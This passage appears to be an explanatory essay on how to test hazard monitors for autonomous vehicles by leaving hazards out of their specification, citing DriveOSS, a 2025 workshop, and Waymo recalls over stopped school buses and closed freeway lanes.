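Engineers can estimate how a monitor handles unspecified hazards by leaving some out of its specification and testing it on them. DriveOSS works this way, and so do the tests described in *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on what its organisers call out-of-label hazards. The organisers consider detecting unexpected objects far from solved, even on ordinary city streets.

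Such a test measures the miss rate, which would otherwise be a guess, but it does not make the monitor any safer. It also covers only hazards similar to the ones left out. The chairs and ladders in DriveOSS are all objects, and somebody had to think of them. A test for robotaxis should also leave out situations made of familiar parts, such as a closed ramp or a flooded lane. Ideally, someone other than the monitor's builders should choose the hazards, because the builders may leave out only what they already know it can handle.

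After a hazard is added to the list, the system's handling of it still needs testing. In 2025, Waymo recalled robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and said corrected software was running across the fleet by 17 November. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record's online register of AI incidents, reports that NHTSA began to examine a year later whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. More driving or more thorough reporting could account for some of these incidents. The freeway problem may also have persisted. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports another recall in November after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, with no final correction available. Both reports come from minor outlets, but if they are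 accurate, cars can keep making the same error after a company has identified the hazard and released a fix.
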